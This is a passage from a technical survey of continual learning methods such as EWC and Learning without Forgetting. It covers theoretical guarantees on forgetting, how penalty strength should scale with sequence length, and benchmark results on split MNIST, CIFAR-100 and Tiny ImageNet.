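For 100 tasks, it starts at $4.3R^2$, rises to $8.4R^2$ by the fiftieth task, and reaches $219R^2$ at the last. Both formulas contain $k$, so the learner has to know the length of the sequence in advance.

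Tasks A and B show why a rising strength helps. Suppose the learner trains on A, B, A and B in turn, starting from $(0,0)$. These are the losses at the end:

| Penalty strength | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1 at every step | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 0 for three steps, then 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Early on, the weights are far from the shared solution, and a penalty mainly slows their approach. By the end they are fairly close. Before the last step, the loss is 0 on A and 0.125 on B. A full step towards B would just swap these losses. A penalty strength of 1 halves the step, which leaves a loss of 0.031 on each task. Levinstein and colleagues prove that training on a whole task with this penalty is equivalent to taking one gradient step on a modified loss, and that the penalty controls the effective size of the step. Raising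 the strength therefore works like the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

These guarantees are of no use for short sequences. The weights never move away from $w^*$, so even if the learner does nothing, the loss can never exceed $\tfrac12R^2D^2$, where $D$ is the initial distance to $w^*$. The guarantee for a fixed strength, $5R^2D^2\ln k/k$, falls below that bound only once there are 36 tasks, and the guarantee for the rising strength, $20R^2D^2/(k+1)$, only once there are 40.

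Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the penalty was necessary for the fast rate or only made it easier to prove. Work in 2026 showed that it was not necessary. Training on each task without a penalty is a form of the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving a system of equations by moving to the nearest solution of one equation after another. In April, Dereziński and Dong (2026) used this connection in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* to improve the unpenalised guarantee to slightly better than $1/k^{3/4}$. They reached $1/k$ in a later paper. In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026) obtained the same rate with a simpler proof in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* and applied it to forgetting in continual linear regression.

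In this setting, training with no penalty achieves the best possible rate, so the gaps in the 2025 table reflected what theorists could prove at the time. A well-timed penalty can still lower the loss by a constant factor, as it does in the four-step example.

Random order is important to all these results. Evron and colleagues proved that random order alone, even without repeated tasks, prevents catastrophic forgetting in a sufficiently long sequence. Tsipory and colleagues studied greedy orders, which always choose the remaining task whose solutions lie farthest from the current weights. On random regression data and on classification tasks made from CIFAR-100, greedy orders lowered the average loss faster than random ones. But Tsipory and colleagues also constructed collections of tasks on which a single greedy pass leaves a substantial loss, however many tasks there are. The guarantee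 for random orders does not cover sequences whose order follows a pattern, which is common in data collected over time.

### The best strength for a longer sequence

Noisy labels, or tasks that differ slightly in their true solutions, give a second reason to restrain the weights. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* that the best fixed regularisation strength in these settings grows as $k/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of tasks. The best strength for 100 tasks is therefore about five times that for 10, and the best strength for 1,000 tasks is about 33 times that for 10.

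In October 2026, Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, extended this to learners that take a limited number of gradient steps on each task, which keeps the weights near their old values much as a penalty does. Their inputs are independent random numbers, and each task has its own true weights, drawn at random around a common mean. The error is the squared distance between the final weights and each task's true weights, averaged over all the tasks. With $N$ steps per task and inputs of variance $v$, the best step size for a long sequence is about

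$$\gamma^* \approx \frac{\ln k + \ln\Gamma}{2Nvk},$$

where the constant $\Gamma$ grows with the distance the weights have to travel and shrinks with the noise.

The formula adds two errors. Let $s = Nv\gamma$ be the share of the remaining distance that the weights cover on each task. After $k$ tasks, the error from the starting point is proportional to $e^{-2sk}$. The error from noise and differences between tasks is proportional to $s$, because larger steps fit the weights more closely to the latest task's peculiarities. The sum is smallest when $s$ is roughly $\ln k/(2k)$. With $\Gamma = 1$, the best share is 12 per cent for 10 tasks, 2.3 per cent for 100 and 0.35 per cent for 1,000. At these settings, early stopping does almost as well as the best equal-importance penalty.

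Karpel and Soudry find no reason to stop early when there is no noise and the tasks do not differ. Their penalty keeps the learner from fitting noise, while the penalty used by Levinstein and colleagues limits interference between tasks whose data constrain different directions.

Karpel and Soudry suggest tuning on a short sequence and scaling the result to a longer one. They checked the rule on MNIST, with the digits split into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. The best step size followed $\ln k/k$ in both a linear model and a network with 200 hidden units. But every task in these tests was the same problem with fresh noise in the labels and, in some runs, in the teacher model that produced them. The tests therefore provide little evidence about sequences of different tasks.

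The rule also fails if the tasks drift. When the true weights follow a sine wave, the best step size stays above zero however long the sequence is. Karpel and Soudry judge the learner in this case only on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the last one. This rewards keeping up with change more than retaining everything, and a penalty that kept growing would eventually stop the learner from keeping up.

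In EWC with a plain sum of importances, the sum already grows in proportion to $k$ if tasks depend on the same weights, as in the running-mean example. The $k/\ln k$ rule is therefore no reason to raise $\lambda$ on longer sequences. In online EWC the importances level off, so the rule would favour a decay closer to 1 on a very long sequence of similar tasks.

### Why networks can stop learning

In both theories, the weights barely move by the end of a long sequence, which is harmless. But in practice, EWC's total score almost stopped rising after the twentieth of MEAL's hundred kitchens.

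Part of the difference comes from timing. The next table shows how far a weight moves towards the new task's solution in a sequence of 100 tasks, assuming every task has a curvature of 1 in that weight.

| Task | Fixed strength | Rising strength | Plain sum of importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| 50 | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| 90 | 22% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 22% | 0.5% | 1% |

Levinstein and colleagues' schedule leaves the weights fairly free for most of the sequence and restricts them sharply only near the end, whereas a plain sum restricts them from early on.

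A larger difference is how much remains to be learned. The guarantees are proportional to $D^2$, the squared distance to the shared solution. They improve with more tasks only if $D$ stays about the same, so learning the early tasks must already produce most of the changes that later ones need. Suppose that each of 100 tasks requires a change of 1 in a weight that no other task uses. A shared solution still exists, but $D^2$ is now 100. The guarantees then allow a loss of 20 or more, although the average loss before any training is only 0.5. Because the tasks do not interfere, a learner without a penalty learns them all perfectly in one pass. With the fixed penalty strength, each weight moves only 22 per cent of the required distance, which leaves 61 per cent of the initial loss. With the rising strength, the learner hardly learns the last task.

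An accurate diagonal penalty would leave those unused weights free. But if the tasks overlap, few weights stay free, and the penalty then resembles one that is far too strong and equal for all weights. MEAL draws its kitchens at random, so a systematic order probably did not cause the plateau. In the linear theory, by the time the penalty is strong, a typical new task is nearly solved before training on it begins. The late kitchens in MEAL, however, evidently still required learning that the penalty prevented.

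Linearity also matters because the curvature of a linear model's loss is the same everywhere, unlike that of a deep network. In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) warn that linear theory may not apply to methods designed for deep networks. They prove error bounds for nonlinear regression, including for penalties on a network's outputs, but still assume that one true function underlies every task.

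### What a penalty can store

Giving every parameter equal importance requires storing only the anchor and the strength, but it limits retention. Levinstein and colleagues prove that, for any schedule of strengths, there are tasks with a shared solution for which the loss on seen tasks is at least a constant times $1/k$ with a probability of at least one in ten.

The full curvature matrix removes this limit in linear regression. If the old weights solve all earlier tasks, the full penalty is zero for any change to the weights that leaves those tasks' answers unchanged. Moving to the shared solution is such a change, and it also solves the new task, so both the loss and the penalty are zero there. The matrix has $d^2$ entries for $d$ weights, however many tasks there are. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) also allows for noisy labels. According to Levinstein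 and colleagues, it proposes a penalty matrix proportional to the sum of the earlier tasks' input covariances, which is the full-matrix version of a plain sum of importances. Its analysis assumes that these covariance matrices commute, meaning the tasks share the same principal directions. This assumption rules out the interference between tasks A and B above.

A diagonal penalty stores $d$ importances and cannot match the full matrix in general, even with perfect estimates. In the example of A and B, the weights are at $(0,0)$ after A, and solving both tasks requires $w_2 = -1$. The equation for B contains only $w_1$, and a diagonal penalty does not link $w_1$ to $w_2$, so $w_2$ stays at 0 for every choice of importances and every $\lambda$. With the full matrix, the penalty depends on the sum of the two weights, as A does, so it pulls $w_2$ down when $w_1$ rises. The deep-network experiments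 with layer-wise curvature showed the same limitation in practice.

A diagonal penalty can still be far better than an equal one. Karpel and Soudry prove that if the solution differs from the starting weights in only a few places, the best diagonal penalty can beat the best equal one by an arbitrarily large factor after a single task without noise. The two are equally good only if every weight must change by the same amount. The proof lets the penalty depend on which weights need to change. EWC would not identify those weights, because all the inputs in the model have the same variance, which makes the Fisher information about equal for every weight.

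### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need to avoid all forgetting, whatever its method. They gave each task a criterion that the weights either meet or fail, such as a loss below some threshold. A learner is optimal if, after each task in every permitted sequence, its weights meet the criteria for all the tasks so far.

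Such a learner has to find a point that lies in every task's passing region. This is at least as hard as deciding whether the new task's region overlaps the region shared by all earlier tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the tasks can produce certain families of regions, including all polytopes (shapes with flat sides). No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

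The main example given for computational hardness, linear regression with a maximum error on each data point, is not very convincing. A learner that stored every limit as a linear inequality could use linear programming to find parameters that satisfy them all in polynomial time. Hardness is more plausible for deep networks, but it would affect a learner that kept all its old data just as much, so it cannot explain why penalty methods lead to more forgetting than replay does.

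The memory theorem is more relevant. Knoblauch and colleagues group weight settings that pass and fail exactly the same tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group that passes all the tasks so far. Under fairly mild conditions on the tasks, an optimal learner must have perfect memory, because it might need a setting from any one of those groups to pass the next task.

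Suppose a learner has ten weights with two possible values each, which gives 1,024 settings. If earlier tasks can rule out any combination of settings, and a later task can require any one of those left, the learner needs 1,024 bits, one for each setting, to record which ones remain. A penalty that stores a ten-bit anchor and ten importances of 32 bits each holds 330 bits.

The theorem rules out perfect retention for a diagonal penalty of fixed size if the tasks are unrestricted. It covers only perfect retention, so it does not show whether such a penalty forgets a little or a lot after a hundred tasks. Restricted tasks may also need much less memory. For example, in linear regression where one solution fits every task, the anchor and the full curvature matrix together describe every solution that fits the tasks seen so far, and their size does not grow with the number of tasks.

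Knoblauch and colleagues think the result explains why replay performs better, particularly over many tasks. They argue that a penalty relies on a strong assumption about the shape of the overlap between tasks, while stored examples let the learner approximate the old tasks directly. This is reasonable, but a small store of examples is not perfect memory either, and the theorem does not compare it with a penalty.

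### Trading memory against error

In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman calculate how the error changes with the size of the penalty. They consider two linear regression tasks with noisy labels and the same true weights. The penalty for the second task protects $r$ directions, and $r$ measures memory. The error is the combined expected loss on both tasks minus its minimum.

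In the simplest version, each input activates a single feature. Suppose both tasks have 1,000 examples, and the first has about 100 for each of ten features. The second task shows each of these features about once. If the penalty protects nine of them, training on the second task refits the tenth from about one noisy example and loses the accurate estimate from the first task. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the first task uses $r+1$ such directions equally, every penalty limited to $r$ directions leaves an error that does not shrink as the number of examples grows.

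The error falls as memory increases, and at some threshold it becomes comparable to the error from training on both tasks together. A full diagonal penalty reaches this level if each feature's importance equals its frequency in the first task, or zero if that frequency is below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Li and colleagues extend this result to more than two tasks, provided the importances match each task in the same way. They also tested penalties of limited size on pairs of permuted and rotated MNIST tasks, and an intermediate amount of memory removed part of the forgetting.

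The favourable result for diagonal penalties depends on no input activating two features at once. The weights then do not interact, so the true curvature is exactly diagonal and EWC's approximation introduces no error. Li and colleagues' result does not bound the error of a diagonal penalty when weights do interact. Karpel and Soudry derive an exact formula for that error after any number of tasks, but they assume that all tasks share the same true weights and that the inputs are independent random numbers. When inputs are correlated or differ systematically from task to task, the size of the error for a penalty like EWC's after fifty or a hundred tasks is still unknown.

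## Learning without forgetting and the drift of its targets

Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in a network's outputs, so it doesn't need estimates of each parameter's importance, which can be wrong. But it can compare outputs only on the new task's images, and in a long task sequence the network that provides the target outputs has already forgotten some of what it learned.

### Recording and matching the old outputs

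Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to add abilities to large image networks whose original training data were no longer available. Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs, and the new task is to recognise vehicles. LwF has four steps:

1. Run every vehicle image through the old network and record the probabilities that the cat-dog head gives.
2. Add a head for vehicles, with random weights.
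3. Train only the new head until it stops improving.
4. Train all the weights, including the old head, on the vehicle labels while matching the recorded outputs.

The recorded outputs need not make sense. The cat-dog head might call a bus a dog with a probability of 0.9, and LwF then tries to keep it at 0.9. Apart from routine weight decay, the loss in the last step is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y_i' \log \hat y_i' .$$

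$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the new labels, and $L_{\text{old}}$ is the distillation loss. It compares the recorded probabilities $y_i$ with the current ones $\hat y_i$, after softening both with a temperature $\tau$:

$$y_i' = \frac{y_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

Li and Hoiem set $\tau$ to 2 and, in most experiments, $\lambda_o$ to 1. For the bus, the recorded probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Because $\tau$ is 2, the loss uses their square roots, 0.95 and 0.32, rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1. If training has moved the head's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the distillation loss is $-0.75\ln 0.5 - 0.25\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. Returning them to 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.131, to its minimum of 0.562.

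The temperature makes small probabilities count for more. With two classes, a recorded probability of 1 per cent becomes 9 per cent, so the network also has to preserve the probability it gave the unlikely answer. The exact form of the loss matters little, though, as Li and Hoiem found this one only slightly better than simpler ways of comparing outputs. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which subtracts a constant from the loss (0.562 in this example) and so leaves the gradients unchanged.

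LwF adds one distillation loss for each old head. By the fiftieth task, the total loss contains 49 of these terms and only one for the new labels, so the penalty grows with the number of tasks, much like a plain sum of importances. Unlike penalties based on stored importances, these terms do not penalise weight changes that leave the old heads' outputs on the new images unchanged.

### Why the new task's images matter

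Ideally, the penalty would measure the loss on task 1's own images and labels. LwF replaces the images with task 2's and the labels with the old network's outputs. Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, derived a bound on the error that this substitution can cause. Let $f$ be the current network with task 1's head, $F$ its feature layers and $f^*$ the network before training on task 2. For an image $x_1$ from task 1 with label $y_1$, and an image $x_2$ from task 2,

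$$\big|\ell(f(x_1),y_1)-\ell(f(x_2),f^*(x_2))\big| \le K_1\lVert F(x_1)-F(x_2)\rVert + K_2\lVert y_1-f^*(x_2)\rVert .$$

The constants $K_1$ and $K_2$ exist if small changes in a function's input can cause only proportionately small changes in its output. The last term is at most the old network's error on task 1 plus the gap between its outputs on the two images. Training on task 2 cannot reduce either part, because $f^*$ is fixed. If the network represents the two tasks' images similarly, the bound is tight and LwF should work well. Otherwise, even perfectly matching the old network's outputs on task 2's images guarantees little about task 1.

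Li and Hoiem's experiments with a single new task fit this account. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on ImageNet to about 57 per cent accuracy. With LwF, adding PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs much like ImageNet's, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points, while adding handwritten digits lowered it by 7.3. Training on ImageNet and the digits together lowered it by only 0.1, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks, and LwF lost accuracy because it had no suitable images on which to check the old one.

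Rannen Triki and colleagues showed that each new task adds another term to the possible difference from joint training. They derived this for their own method, which extends LwF with a small autoencoder for each task to preserve that task's most useful features. They expected most of the added terms to stay small because the autoencoders shrink differences between images, a protection that plain LwF lacks. The analysis gives only an upper limit on the error.

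### One picture through three later tasks

LwF normally keeps only the latest network, so it has to recompute the targets for every old head at the start of each task. The next table shows how the cat-dog head's output changes for one picture of a cat. Suppose the head's score for "cat" starts 2.2 above its score for "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, and each later task lowers this margin by 0.5.

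| Training on | Source of the cat-dog head's targets | Images | Probability of "cat" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | True labels | Task 1 | 0.90 |
| Task 2 | Network after task 1 | Task 2 | 0.85 |
| Task 3 | Network after task 2 | Task 3 | 0.77 |
| Task 4 | Network after task 3 | Task 4 | 0.67 |

Let $f_t$ be the head's output after task $t$. Its total change is

$$f_4-f_1=(f_2-f_1)+(f_3-f_2)+(f_4-f_3).$$

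During task 4, LwF penalises only the difference between the current network's outputs and those of $f_3$, and only on task 4's images. The loss no longer includes $f_1$. If the network's predictions for cats have become less confident by then, LwF preserves the less confident predictions. Online EWC also moves its anchor after every task, but it keeps a record of which weights mattered for earlier tasks.

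The model's answer for this picture stays correct through task 5 and changes to "dog" after task 6. A test over five tasks would show no forgetting on it, even though most of the margin had gone. The example assumes that every step lowers the margin. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and the margin would shrink much more slowly, if at all.

A learner could avoid the moving reference by saving a copy of the network after each task, but the memory needed would grow with every task, and the images would still come from the new task. Peng and colleagues analyse both the moving reference and the saved copies, but their theory uses stored samples of old tasks, so it covers a form of replay and not LwF. Their guarantee gives older tasks exponentially less weight. Without this weighting, the error bound could grow exponentially, which would allow severe compounding but not prove that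 it happens.

### Losses over short sequences

Li and Hoiem tested LwF on two sequences with three new tasks each. They split VOC's labels into transport, animals and objects, and added them in turn to a network trained on photographs of places. They also added large, medium and small rooms from MIT Scenes, a set of indoor photographs, to a network trained on ImageNet. LwF lost accuracy on older tasks more slowly than plain training did, but on the original task it fell behind joint training as more tasks were added. The VOC sequence was an easy test of drift between the new tasks, because all three used the same images with different labels.

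Rannen Triki and colleagues used separate datasets, which is harder. They trained AlexNet with LwF on MIT Scenes and then on a set of bird photographs, starting from either ImageNet or a set of flowers. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| First task | Tested on | Before Scenes | After Scenes | After Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 57.0 | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet | Scenes | | 65.0 | 63.5 |
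| Flowers | Flowers | 86.4 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Flowers | Scenes | | 62.2 | 59.1 |

Errors clearly built up over two steps, but a reference that had already drifted did not make the second step more damaging. Training on birds lowered ImageNet performance by 2.6 points when it came straight after ImageNet, and by 2.1 points when Scenes came in between. For flowers, the drops were 4.4 and 2.6 points.

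*Expert Gate* (2016) tested LwF on a similar sequence of scenes, birds and flowers, starting from an ImageNet network. Accuracy on scenes fell from 63.9 per cent to 61.8 after birds and 61.2 after flowers. The paper attributes this to accumulated errors and worsening targets, but does not test them separately from other causes. LwF had more trouble learning birds, reaching 53.9 per cent when trained after scenes, compared with 58.0 when trained directly from the ImageNet network. *Expert Gate* suggests that degraded targets add noise to new learning. It also found that LwF could harm the new task when the two datasets were unrelated, as with flowers and cars.

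### Oren and Wolf's defence

By 2021, most researchers thought that LwF worked for two tasks but failed on long sequences. Oren and Wolf's *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) argued that much of this reputation came from outdated networks and training settings. They divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into 40 tasks of five classes. They gave each task its own head and always specified which one to use. They kept Li and Hoiem's temperature and penalty strength but left out the warm-up step and weight decay.

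The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last task, over five runs. The two rows for AlexNet-like networks with augmentation come from the appendix to *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*.

| Network | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like, dropout | 36.6 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 25.0 |
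| The same, augmentation | 38.0 | 30.1 | 31.6 | 25.9 |
| AlexNet-like, no dropout | 56.6 | 67.0 | 75.5 | 66.9 |
| The same, augmentation | 69.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.2 |
| ResNet, 62 layers | 58.9 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 20 layers | 64.2 | 71.2 | 79.4 | 72.6 |
| The same, augmentation | 80.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 78.6 |
| The same, joint training | 85.3 | 89.9 | 93.2 | 86.7 |

Dropout made the largest difference. Over 20 tasks, the AlexNet-like network lost an average of 54.4 points on earlier tasks with dropout and 3.1 without it. Adding these losses back to the final accuracies shows that the network with dropout had first learned each task slightly better, to about 83 per cent instead of 78, but then forgot most of it. Oren and Wolf explain that dropout weakens the penalty by switching off random units while the network is being trained to match its old outputs.

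Li and Hoiem also used dropout without such a collapse, but they started from networks trained on very large datasets and used at most a tenth of the original learning rate. The damage may therefore occur only in networks trained from scratch.

Augmentation randomly changes the training images, here by flipping them, shifting them slightly and altering their colours. Oren and Wolf expected it to bring the tasks' input distributions closer together and so reduce forgetting. On 20 tasks, it raised the wide ResNet's accuracy by 7.2 points, about 5 from learning each task better and about 2 from forgetting less. The AlexNet-like network reached 83.5 per cent with augmentation and no dropout, 3.1 points below the wide ResNet, so the newer design mattered less than either change to training. Accuracy improved with extra width but not with extra depth.

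Accuracy rises as the number of tasks grows from 5 to 20, partly because the tasks become easier, with five classes each instead of 20. The gap to joint training is therefore a fairer measure. With augmentation, LwF was 5.0 points below joint training on 5 tasks, 6.2 on 10 and 6.6 on 20. The average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks also grew, from 0.2 to 1.5 points. On the 40 Tiny ImageNet tasks, this loss was 2.1 points, and the network could still learn new tasks at the end. These losses are small, so LwF does not necessarily break down on long sequences.

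However, they refute it only under favourable conditions. All the tasks in a sequence came from one dataset, with classes in random order, so images from a new task were a reasonable substitute for old ones. Rannen Triki and colleagues saw losses of several points after only two changes of dataset. Oren and Wolf also limited their case to task-incremental learning.

### When the network does not know the task

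*Learning without Isolation* (2025) tested LwF both with and without the task's identity. These are its accuracies in per cent with an 18-layer ResNet:

| Dataset | Task identity | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Given | 80.0 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Not given | 44.7 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Given | 59.7 | 63.5 | 70.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Not given | 26.8 | 20.1 | 13.1 |

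When the task is given, the results support Oren and Wolf's defence, but the defence does not extend to class-incremental learning. After 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, LwF could usually pick the right class from the five in a given task but rarely from all hundred. The network had mostly kept the distinctions within each task but had never learned to compare classes from different tasks, so drifting targets cannot explain most of this collapse.

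The earlier results in *iCaRL* (2016) need the same caution. Its class-incremental version of LwF became much less accurate when CIFAR-100's classes arrived in more, smaller batches. Rannen Triki and colleagues cite this as evidence that errors build up. But the network also tended to choose recently learned classes, which would lower accuracy even if its targets were perfect.

Another comparison in *iCaRL* gives better evidence about distillation. Two of its variants replayed up to 2,000 stored images and classified with the network's own outputs, but only one used the distillation loss. Neither is LwF, because both keep old data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all stages of training.

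| Batches of classes | LwF, no stored data | Replay only | Replay and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| 20 | 32.6 | 56.7 | 50.9 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 57.0 | 36.6 |

Distillation raised the score by 6.7 points with two batches and lowered it by 20.4 with fifty. This is consistent with the targets getting worse at every round, although smaller batches also change other things, and *iCaRL* did not measure the targets directly.

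Batch normalisation can also make it harder to match the new network's outputs to the old one's. It relies on running averages of the data. The frozen old network keeps its averages from earlier tasks, while the new network updates its own. *Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) found that these averages quickly diverge on new data, which raises the distillation loss. Training then changes weights to compensate and overwrites old knowledge for no benefit. Updating the averages in both networks on the new data reduced the distillation loss and made the network more stable over the sequence. Oren and Wolf's ResNets used batch normalisation and still retained 40 tasks, so the problem is evidently manageable when the tasks are similar and the network is told which task it faces.

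### Moving references in recent work

Some language-model research uses "self-distillation" for a different procedure. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a model with a demonstration in its prompt to teach the same model without the demonstration. They report that one model acquired several skills in sequence without losing performance. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested a related method and found it good for specialising in one task but fragile for continual learning. These teachers supply the new skill as well as preserving old ones, so little can be inferred about LwF from either result.

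An experiment in *STABLE* (November 2026) bears more directly on whether a moving reference must cause compounding errors. Its optimiser, which does not use distillation, limits how far each task can move the network from the solution it inherited and resets that reference after every task. On 100 tasks made from ImageNet-R, average forgetting was 4.2 points after 10 tasks, 8.6 after 50 and 9.9 after 100. The oldest third of the tasks had lost 11.7 points, slightly less than the middle third's 12.4, whereas steady drift would have made the oldest tasks lose the most.

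According to *STABLE*, this is because each new reference already supports all the earlier tasks and training ends close to that reference. LwF stays close to its reference only in its outputs on the new task's images, so it could still drift if the images change a great deal from task to task.

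## Results on split image benchmarks

Much of the evidence on EWC, SI and LwF comes from split benchmarks, where the same method can score close to 100 per cent or do no better than a network without any penalty. The test condition explains most of this range, and the optimiser, network size and number of tasks explain much of the rest.

### One sequence under three test conditions

van de Ven and Tolias trained the same kind of network on the five tasks of split MNIST under all three conditions. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and took 2,000 training steps on each task. They chose the strength of each weight penalty by trying a wide range of values, and ran every method 20 times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the fifth task. Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitations of old digits, which then join the new task's training data.

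| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

EWC closes 92 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training in task-incremental learning, 12 per cent in domain-incremental learning and 0.1 per cent in class-incremental learning. All three cases use the same images in the same order, and the same hidden layers in the network.

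A network scores 20 per cent if it recognises every 8 and 9 but labels every earlier digit as an 8 or a 9. This score is therefore not evidence of retention, even though it is twice what guessing among ten digits would give.

Even the task-incremental result depended on careful tuning. EWC needed penalty strengths several orders of magnitude above the usual range, and van de Ven and Tolias think this is why some earlier studies had found it ineffective on the same test. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the trained network is very confident and its Fisher information is tiny. The penalty therefore has little effect unless $\lambda$ is huge.

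### Comparison with simple baselines

Plain training left little room for improvement in task-incremental learning, and changing the optimiser can achieve most of the improvement that was still possible. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network of the same size on split MNIST with three optimisers. They also tried a penalty that gives every weight equal importance. They used the Adam optimiser with all the penalties. The figures are average accuracies in per cent over ten runs.

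| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Plain training, gradient descent | 98.0 | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| Plain training, Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Equal importances | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Online EWC | 98.0 | 57.3 | 19.8 |
| SI | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| MAS | 99.2 | 68.6 | 19.5 |
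| Replay of stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |

In task-incremental learning, EWC gains about four points over plain training with Adam but does slightly worse than plain gradient descent. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. Weights used heavily in earlier tasks then take smaller steps later, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that this explains Adagrad's good result. The sum resembles an accumulated Fisher estimate, so Adagrad may provide some of EWC's protection without requiring an anchor or knowledge of task boundaries.

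The penalty with equal importances scored higher than EWC under all three conditions, so EWC's estimates of which weights matter brought no measurable benefit over five easy tasks. MAS scored higher than equal importances when the task was named. It also led in the domain-incremental condition, but its scores there varied so much between runs that the lead means little.

Hsu and colleagues also gave replay the same amount of memory as online EWC and SI, which store about 1.1 million extra numbers for this network, enough for 1,100 digit images. Replaying these images raised class-incremental accuracy from 20 to 91 per cent, and compressing the images to fit 4,400 in the same space raised it to 96 per cent. A weight penalty therefore saves no memory over replay on this benchmark, though it may still be the only choice where privacy rules forbid keeping old data.

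### Dividing the same dataset into more tasks

For sequences of more than five tasks, researchers use datasets with more classes. Dividing CIFAR-100 and its 50,000 training images into more tasks leaves fewer classes and images in each task, as the next table shows. The last column gives the class-incremental score of a network that correctly classifies every image from the latest task and none from earlier ones.

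| Tasks | Classes per task | Training images per task | Guessing when the task is named | Only the latest task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 2,500 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 2% |

The rising guessing rate helps explain why Oren and Wolf's task-incremental accuracies increased with the number of tasks. When the guessing rate is subtracted from their scores for a wide ResNet with augmentation, the trend reverses, with LwF achieving 94 per cent of joint training's gain over guessing on 5 tasks, 92 per cent on 10 and 91 per cent on 20.

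Class-incremental accuracy moves the other way. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) report results for EWC and LwF on several datasets split into equal tasks. They took the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet figures from an earlier paper and ran the bird and aircraft experiments themselves, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

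| Dataset | Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | | 31.2 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LwF | | 32.8 | 17.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LwF | | 26.1 | 15.0 |
| Birds, 200 species | EWC | 21.6 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| Birds, 200 species | LwF | 44.3 | 30.4 | 19.4 |
| Aircraft | EWC | 24.3 | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| Aircraft | LwF | 39.0 | 28.0 | 14.7 |

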